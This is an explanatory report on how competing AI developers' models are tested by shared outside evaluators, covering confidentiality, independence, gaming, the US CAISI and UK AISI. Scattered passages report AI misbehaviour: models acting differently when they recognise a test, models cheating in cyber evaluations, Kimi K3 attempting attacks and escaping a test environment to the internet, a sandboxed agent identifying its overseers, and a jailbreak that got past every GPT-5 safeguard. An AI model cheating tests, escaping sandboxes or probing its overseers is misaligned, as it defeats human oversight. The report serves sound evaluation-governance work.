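# How shared AI testing is governed when competing developers submit their models

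## Why competitors use the same tester, and what can go wrong

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model evaluation as an empirical assessment of a model's safety properties, capabilities and risks. Testers may run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They may also try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming, or ask specialists to judge the danger in one subject, such as biology. Much of the work needs no human marker. In an automated evaluation, a repeatable procedure presents the items and scores the answers, often using another language model as the scorer, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes. Earlier evaluations often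 put questions to a model as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testers now also give models tools and a task to carry out.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, test their own models in these ways. Many also have outside bodies test them, often before public release, and competitors often choose the same body. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites a report by the evaluator Apollo Research on OpenAI's o1 model. Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

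### Why rivals share a tester

The most obvious reason competitors use the same tester is credibility. A developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also wants to sell it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to judge risk. An outside tester that the developer lets in is supposed to have both access and credibility. As evidence that this works, they cite pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Several of the authors work for organisations that perform such assessments, so they may have an interest in recommending more of them.

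Rivals' own results are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes that assessors have no common technical standards, so they design and analyse their tests differently. Using one tester that runs the same tasks with the same scoring on both models removes much of that difference, provided each developer allows similar access and time. The tester can also apply what it learns from one company's model when testing another's, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit but the companies may regard as a leak.

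Competing developers often have little choice but to use the same tester. The Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and few people have both the skill to draw out a model's full abilities and deep knowledge of a dangerous subject. A company also cannot simply hire some kinds of expertise. The Forum considers outside assessment especially useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise to run tests themselves. That favours a government institute for questions about nuclear weapons.

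### Developer, contractor and third party

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluators by their relationship to the developer. Developers do first-party testing themselves and hire contractors for second-party testing. Third-party evaluators neither belong to the developer nor work under its direction. According to the report, third-party evaluation has three strengths: thousands of people are willing to take part, they are more diverse than any company's staff, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

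Few of the bodies that test frontier models before release fit that description. They are a handful of specialists under contract, so they are fewer and much less diverse, and their independence depends on the contract's terms. In excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements, the assessor is a "Supplier", its work product is confidential information, and it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI calls these assessors third parties, but by Bommasani and colleagues' standard of entanglement they are somewhere between contractors and third parties.

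What an outside tester does for a developer matters as much as the contract between them. The Forum counts three kinds of outside work as third-party assessment, which are checking the developer's own results, testing the model by independent methods, and adding expertise to the developer's team. A biologist who designs an internal test for a developer is doing a contractor's work, regardless of who employs her.

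### Forms of access

What a tester can find depends on what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. The main forms are these:

| Form of access | What the tester can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, after release | Query the product as a customer does | Safeguards can hide the model's full abilities, and any harm may already have begun |
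| Private interface, before release ("black-box") | Query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning | Results depend heavily on how well the tester prompts |
| Version with safeguards removed ("helpful-only") | See what the model can do when it refuses nothing | A malicious tester could misuse it |
| Model internals ("grey-box" if partial, "white-box" if full) | Read the probabilities behind each word; with full access, inspect and alter the model's internal states | The tester may be able to reconstruct parts of the design |
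| Internal records | Read about training data, the developer's own test results and its safety measures | Competitors could copy the methods, and attackers could exploit the weaknesses |
| Presence on site | Read documents and question staff in the developer's offices | The developer must spend staff time on supervision |

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators work through the public interface. Even that can be risky for testers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Bommasani and colleagues report that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. On-site arrangements range from a supervised reading room to an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access much like an employee's.

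Lowering a model's safeguards for testing creates another risk. OpenAI (2026) explained in a notice that some outside cyber evaluations do this to measure a model's underlying ability. Two testing partners had reported incidents in which model activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

The easiest way to limit outside testing is to limit the time allowed for it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

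### Confidentiality

In a hypothetical case, two rivals, Alder and Birch, each plan to release a model on 1 June. At the start of May, both send their models to the same small non-profit tester.

For a month, the tester's staff know things about Birch that Alder would pay to learn, such as its model's release date and scores. If the tester can read the model's word probabilities, it may also be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. If it has attacked the safeguards, it has a list of ways around them, which would help criminals as well as Alder. Charnock and colleagues also warn that tacit knowledge can pass between companies inadvertently. For example, an analyst who learns how Birch solved a problem still knows it when she talks to Alder's engineers the next day.

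They think leaks are unlikely and that precautions already used in other industries can manage the danger. These include accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, logs of who opened which file, and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers. All of these protect files better than they protect information people remember.

Secrecy can also keep safety findings from the public. Suppose the tester finds that Birch's model gives real help with a cyberattack. Under terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the developer has not released by the proposed publication date. A finding about a model that Birch shelved, or about an early version that differed from the released one, would stay secret unless Birch agreed to publication. The terms of the agreement would also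 be confidential. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by three evaluators, Apollo Research, METR and Irregular, that came out after such a review. Testers can therefore get approval to publish, but readers of those reports cannot tell what the review removed.

Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know at least how much time and access the tester had, whether the developer paid, and what the tester could not disclose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes tiered disclosure. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report. A business that uses the model would receive the findings about its own system, policymakers would receive anonymous results pooled across evaluations,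 and the public would receive a structured statement of scope, overall result and limitations. Alder would then learn only what the public learns about Birch. The scheme assumes there is an oversight body with the power to require it.

### Independence

The tester depends more on Alder and Birch than they do on it. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that gets a harsh report in May might not invite the tester back in the autumn. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

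OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, which some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors can still be swayed by the wish for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Sharing a tester helps a little, since a tester with several clients depends less on each one, but there are so few frontier developers that losing even one would hurt the tester.

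Evaluators and developers are also tied through their staff. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own employees and contractors, and that the two groups often share friends and assumptions about which risks matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that banning everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. The minimum terms it proposes are full editorial control for the evaluators, disclosure and management of conflicts, no significant commercial ties, and no reward that depends on the outcome. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) added that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Because the pool is so small, that rule would disqualify many of the people best able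 to do the work.

A government institute is influenced less by developers' money than by the government's wishes. Ministers can decide which risks it examines or drops. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of both political and commercial influence, and they favour private auditors under public oversight, partly so that no single institution controls all AI oversight. They also object to relying on government testers because agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and to keep up with new models.

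### Gaming

Alder may want a good report more than an accurate one. It can submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it means to sell, though the two versions can also differ innocently, since a model may change a good deal during a month of testing. If Alder knows or guesses the questions, it can train the model on them, and the score then measures memory. It can also publish selectively, for example by reporting only results with the safeguards switched on, or by testing many versions in private and announcing the highest score (best-of-N selection). Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a score can mislead even when the developer has been honest.

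A shared tester raises the stakes. If Alder games the test and Birch does not, a side-by-side comparison punishes Birch for its honesty.

The usual defence against preparation is a hold-out set, a group of questions that the tester keeps from all developers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has launched a voluntary programme based on this principle, called AI Technology Evaluation. It runs models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment, with common metrics and scoring. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the tester write down the exact model version, the methods and the evidence it needs before testing starts, to counter the other tricks. The findings would not apply to an updated model. The tester could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding records.

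### Why the remedies conflict

A secret test is harder to game, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sound, whether the marking is right, or whether a high score indicates that a model is dangerous. They have to trust the tester, whose independence is in doubt. If the tester publishes the questions, anyone can check them, but developers can train their next models on them.

Other remedies also reduce one problem while making another worse. Deeper access makes a test more rigorous but gives the tester more confidential information that could leak. Separate teams for Alder and Birch would protect their secrets, but would weaken comparisons and double the demand for scarce staff. Rotating evaluators helps keep them from growing too close to the developer, but it breaks continuity, and each newcomer must learn the developer's systems from scratch.

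Better software may solve some of these problems. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed in March 2026 to do joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing across organisations. They aim to run evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. At best, a tester could put secret questions to a secret model without either side seeing the other's material, though outsiders still wouldn't know whether the questions were any good. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must first become more efficient on large computations and less burdensome to run.

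### Who controls the test

Adan and colleagues analyse control over an evaluation using a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test runs on). Access covers how long and on what terms evaluators may use those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits its setting. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely, continue from one model release to the next, and probe for faults without risking their access.

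Evaluators fall into four categories, depending on whether they can design tests and whether they can run them. Those who can do both have "constrained independence", limited mainly by resources. Those who design a test but depend on others to run it are in "dependent innovation". Those who run tests that others designed have "execution without design". Those who only contribute labour or data are in "extractive collaboration".

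Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. In the African projects, design authority alone never gave more than partial independence. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for a 2025 exercise on AI agents, but no document shows that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues concede that the finding is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They have not yet studied testers of rival companies, though they plan to include evaluators in high-income countries.

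The framework still fits the invented case well, because the non-profit writes its own tests but Alder and Birch control the models and can withdraw them whenever they like. This is dependent innovation, so the non-profit can be expected to be only partly independent at most.

Kalkar and colleagues describe what frontier developers largely control today: what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Their list suggests most of the five questions worth putting to any testing arrangement:

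1. Who grants access, and who can withdraw it?
2. Who pays the tester, and could the tester survive without that money?
3. Who holds the test, meaning the questions, the scoring and the machines it runs on?
4. Who may publish, and who may delay or cut the report?
5. What happens after a bad result? Kalkar and colleagues want the developer to answer in writing, the tester to retest any fix, and unresolved findings to stay on the record. Where testing is voluntary, the developer may be free to release the model anyway.

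## The United States testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI)

The US government tests frontier models through a small office in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

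The centre cannot force a developer to submit or change a model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

### The agreements with five developers

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies, so a company that signed with the US institute could expect the British one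 to learn something about its model too.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

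The stated purpose had also changed. In 2024 the emphasis was on safety research and ways to reduce risk. The 2026 agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. This gives the centre a reason to pass on what it learns, but the developers would like it to tell as few people as possible.

Three features of the 2026 agreements affect how widely a company's secrets are shared. First, developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, the versions that would do most harm if they leaked. Second, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists the centre convenes from several agencies. Third, the agreements support testing in classified environments. This lets the government use questions it could never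 send to a company, such as questions about nuclear weapons, but a developer whose staff lack clearance may be unable to check the questions or the marking.

Five competitors therefore send their most sensitive products to one small office, where people from an unknown number of other agencies may see them. The companies presumably negotiated rules about who may see what, but neither announcement included the text of an agreement, and none of the texts appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has the right to make redactions, how long the centre may keep a model, or whether it may publish a finding over a company's objection.

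By Monday 11 May, six days after the announcement of the 2026 agreements was published, visitors to the page got an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to the centre's general website. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing continued.

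The public cannot read what limits the companies obtained, but the government has been more open about arrangements between its own departments. A memorandum published by the Department of Energy (2024) lets NIST, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the national laboratories exchange information as needed for their joint work on AI.

### What NIST's consortium agreement covers

NIST does publish agreements for some of its other AI work. The most complete is the 2023 template for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group that organisations join by contributing expertise, data, products or models. Members can include competitors, so the template has to cover confidentiality.

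A member that hands over sensitive material marks it as proprietary, and NIST is not allowed to share that material with other members. If Alder and Birch, the two invented rivals, both joined, Alder could show NIST part of its design without Birch seeing it. Alder is responsible for applying the label, which is easy with a document but much harder with something a NIST researcher works out while using the model.

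The template also contains a freedom-of-information exception, which private testers don't need. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a company's competitors, can request a federal agency's records, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release.

A 30-day review before publication leaves time to find proprietary material in a draft. If NIST is then free to publish, members have much less control over publication than OpenAI, whose outside assessors need its written approval.

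Clause 4.6 of this template leaves national-security testing of specific models to the separate, unpublished testing agreements. Those may contain similar clauses, since the same agency is a party to them, but there is no public evidence that they do, or that Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 days to review a report on one of its models.

NIST has since renamed the consortium and tightened the limits on what its members can say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement allows a member to make only one prescribed public statement about the consortium, which includes a sentence saying that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and endorses none. Members may repost announcements that NIST originally published, and NIST asks to review and clear opinion articles before they appear. Some of these rules are probably meant to stop companies from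 advertising membership as a seal of approval, but they also make it harder for a member to criticise the consortium's work.

A second template covers ARIA, a NIST research programme that measures how robust submitted models are. In the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, NIST agrees not to use the programme to test models for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so developers need not worry that a regulator will hold a poor result against them. The national-security tests come with no such public commitment, because their purpose is to inform the government.

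### How Executive Order 14409 works

In June 2026 the government added a second route for testing models before release, with the security agencies in charge. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns a single kind of danger, which is advanced cyber capability. President Trump signed it on 2 June. Its testing section sets out the following steps:

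1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult NIST among others.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting officials from the White House and other agencies, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
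3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for appropriate protection against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
5. The developer and the government together select these trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

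Power companies and banks could then look for security flaws in their systems before criminals had the same tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse for the software vulnerabilities found in such searches.

The period lasts at most thirty days and ends before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It also states that nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss dangers: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short.

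Participation soon looked less optional. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models. *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, states that public access to both models stopped worldwide within 90 minutes. It adds that the bureau relied on an export-control authority that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. By its account, Mythos 5 came back at first only for trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain secret, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in June to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government.

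A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review must now consider how the government might respond to a refusal. Adam Conner, in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists unresolved issues, including which models the arrangement covers, who has access to its rules, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect the British institute.

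The testing centre seems to have had little say in the June decisions. It had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before access stopped, and its director informed himself about the model's abilities and met the company. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that account is right, the government had expert evidence available but decided mostly on other grounds.

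### What needs to be secret

Part of the review has to be secret. A company that had read the cyber benchmark could train its model to do badly on it and so stay under the threshold, or to do well and advertise the score. Attackers might also learn something from some of the tasks. Foreign spies who saw results on an unreleased model would learn which company's systems were worth breaking into. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepts the general point in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He calls the NSA's expertise critical and warns that adversaries may steal or sabotage American technology.

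Centralised review also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that if federal systems hold sensitive details of many companies' models, they become a more attractive target.

Protect Democracy asked only for the procedures: the text of the voluntary framework, the terms for taking part, the participants, and the rules for granting or withholding access. It does not dispute that the benchmark should be classified. Knowing the procedures would not help anyone pass the cyber test, but it would help a company left out of the scheme find out why, and help an independent evaluator learn whether the government already tests for a particular danger.

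The government finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to the Protect Democracy complaint, a White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. Semafor reported in September that a select group of technology companies had received a preview. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. The companies that received the preview therefore know more than their competitors about how the government will judge their models. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that this administration has a record of using regulatory power to make companies compete with each other for favourable treatment.

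The lawsuit has so far produced little. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, but in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic who read them, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. That month the two sides agreed on the request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The accompanying index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

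The government cited three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act for that document. Exemption 1 protects classified national-security information, Exemption 3 protects information that other statutes make secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the document mixes classified and unclassified passages. The government also says it cannot separate out any part for release.

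### The objection to one judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, raises a different objection, which is that under the order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, or the staff apply it wrongly, no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to notice.

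The order's wording is less clear than this suggests. It assigns "such a determination" to the director right after mentioning the threshold, and does not separately specify who judges an individual model. The Federation's reading is still the natural one, because the order gives no one else the job of designating models. The order also requires the director to consult other officials, and three departments share the work of building the benchmark, but consultation inside the executive branch is no substitute for an outside check.

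The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term sponsorship. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The centres would assess the models, and federal officials with security clearances would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

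An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the Federation thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts. Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the assessors would be checking part of the organisation that funds them. They would be well placed to catch technical errors, but might find it harder to tell the NSA's director that the whole benchmark measures the wrong thing.

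### The halt to public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, describes the pause as part of a dispute inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

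Politicians from both parties objected. In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", since open findings help other researchers and AI companies. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

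The halt was not complete. In July, after it had begun, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American centre and the British institute had tested its cyber capabilities together. In the passage Khanna quotes, they found that the model would try to write code for exploiting software flaws and to carry out attacks, and that its safeguards did not stop it. The passage gives no success rate for these attempts. Khanna adds that in August the same model escaped from a different testing environment and reached the open internet.

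Kimi K3 fits an older pattern in which the centre says much more about Chinese models than about American ones. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation that reported shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published another of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Senator Budd's office values these reports because they help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The centre's work on China uses American models as the standard of comparison.

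Reports devoted to an American model are rarer. The centre and the British institute published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Most of the more than 40 evaluations that the centre had finished by May 2026 have no comparable public report. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from the American centre. The centre may have found nothing important or reported its findings only in secret, or the companies may have left them out.

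Access explains some of the difference. Anyone can download the Chinese models in question, so the centre needs no agreement with their makers and owes them no confidentiality. American developers submit unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. Policy is another reason, since the AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. Khanna complains that recent reports no longer cover even these questions.

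This puts the centre in an awkward position, because it is supposed to measure neutrally. Readers can learn from the US government that a Chinese model attempted cyberattacks, but often not how an American competitor behaved on the same tasks. Even if all the published findings are correct, the choice of which findings to publish favours the companies that signed agreements with the centre.

### Directors, money and the White House

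The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and lasted four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes him as reportedly pushed out, and Transformer says the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals could reasonably have asked how a recent Anthropic employee would handle their secrets, but conflict-of-interest rules can address that concern. If he was removed partly because the administration dislikes his former employer, future candidates have reason to think that the choice of director may depend on which company is in favour.

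His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Fall resigned, while Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still had both jobs in early November.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

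*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one, because nobody has to put in writing who may change a finding. Critics told the news agency they feared that the administration would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry.

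Others think closer ties to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacks. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and estimates that the British institute has nearly six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI, which submits its models for testing, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

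Working beside the president's advisers would give the centre's officials a better chance of influencing decisions. In June the centre had tested a model that the government was about to take offline, but it apparently could not get its evidence taken into account. However, the White House reportedly removed Burns and stopped the reports, and nothing in the new arrangement would prevent it from doing so again. Influence inside the government also does little for outsiders who want to know whether a model is safe, unless the centre can publish its findings.

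The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft bill would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private verifiers. Transformer expects a legal mandate to protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it recruit, but warns that funding alone, even at British levels, might not give it the authority to do its job.

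## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's testing institute has far more money than the American centre but no more legal power. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It therefore doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, but it does need their models, which it has no legal power to demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

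### Promises and memoranda

The arrangement dates from November 2023, when companies at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park agreed that governments should test their models before release, according to an early AISI report. The agreement set no penalty for a company that backed out. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing unreleased models. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research and model access.

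In 2025 the government added memoranda of understanding with individual developers. According to AISI, those with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. The published texts with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and cover much besides testing, such as the use of AI in public services. This gives companies that hope for government business a reason not to offend the institute, and ministers who hope for investment a reason not to accuse a company of breaking its word.

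Other developers have different terms. Google DeepMind's December 2025 memorandum set up a research partnership, with shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Microsoft's May 2026 agreement covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. AISI therefore writes papers with some of the companies whose products it judges. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the researchers probably learn a good deal from it, but a rival without such a partnership could fairly ask whether it gets the same treatment.

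### What AISI tests and what it publishes

AISI explained in October 2024 that it chooses systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. Its first priorities were misuse (help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks) and effects on society. It has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research, and it has attacked the monitoring systems that companies use internally.

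The institute designs many of its own tests. For cyber capability it uses "ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into over many steps. It gives away Inspect, the software on which it runs evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. In early 2024 AISI announced that it would keep details of its testing methods confidential, so that developers could not prepare for them, and would publish only selected results. Outsiders therefore have to trust AISI about many of the tests, even though they can examine the software.

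Test results can mislead even when the test is kept secret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The same month it showed that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Comparing two competitors' models fairly requires giving both the same budget, and a low budget can make both look safer than they are.

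AISI's publications have become more specific over time. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations, the joint reports with the American institute, against 22 models that AISI had evaluated anonymously. The anonymous tests consisted of 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards, and every model's safeguards failed against some of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also pools results, from models released between 2022 and October 2025. Pooling lets the institute warn the public about a general weakness without embarrassing any single developer, but it does not help a hospital or bank that wants to know which model has the weaker safeguards.

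In 2026 AISI published more results that named the models tested. The Star reports that the institute released its findings on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. Evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra followed. These reports mostly cover cyber capability and model misbehaviour. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the institute holds back biological findings because they are dangerous, because the developer objected, or because there was little to report.

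Contracts alone cannot guarantee confidentiality between companies. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment, or sandbox, on its research platform. Despite the countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI does not mention any leak of a developer's secrets. But if Birch's model could find traces of a test on Alder's, and Birch could read what its model wrote, Birch would learn about its rival even if nobody at the institute disclosed anything.

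### From a finding to a repair

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how a finding reaches the developer. OpenAI gave AISI early access to the model and reported the results in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. The testers found several ways to get past the model's own refusals. A separate monitor, which scans the model's output for dangerous content, flagged the resulting answers, but one method got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still repairing that fault when it published the card, and it did not delay the release for the repair. It argued that anyone who developed such an attack would have set off many alarms along the way and eventually lost their account.

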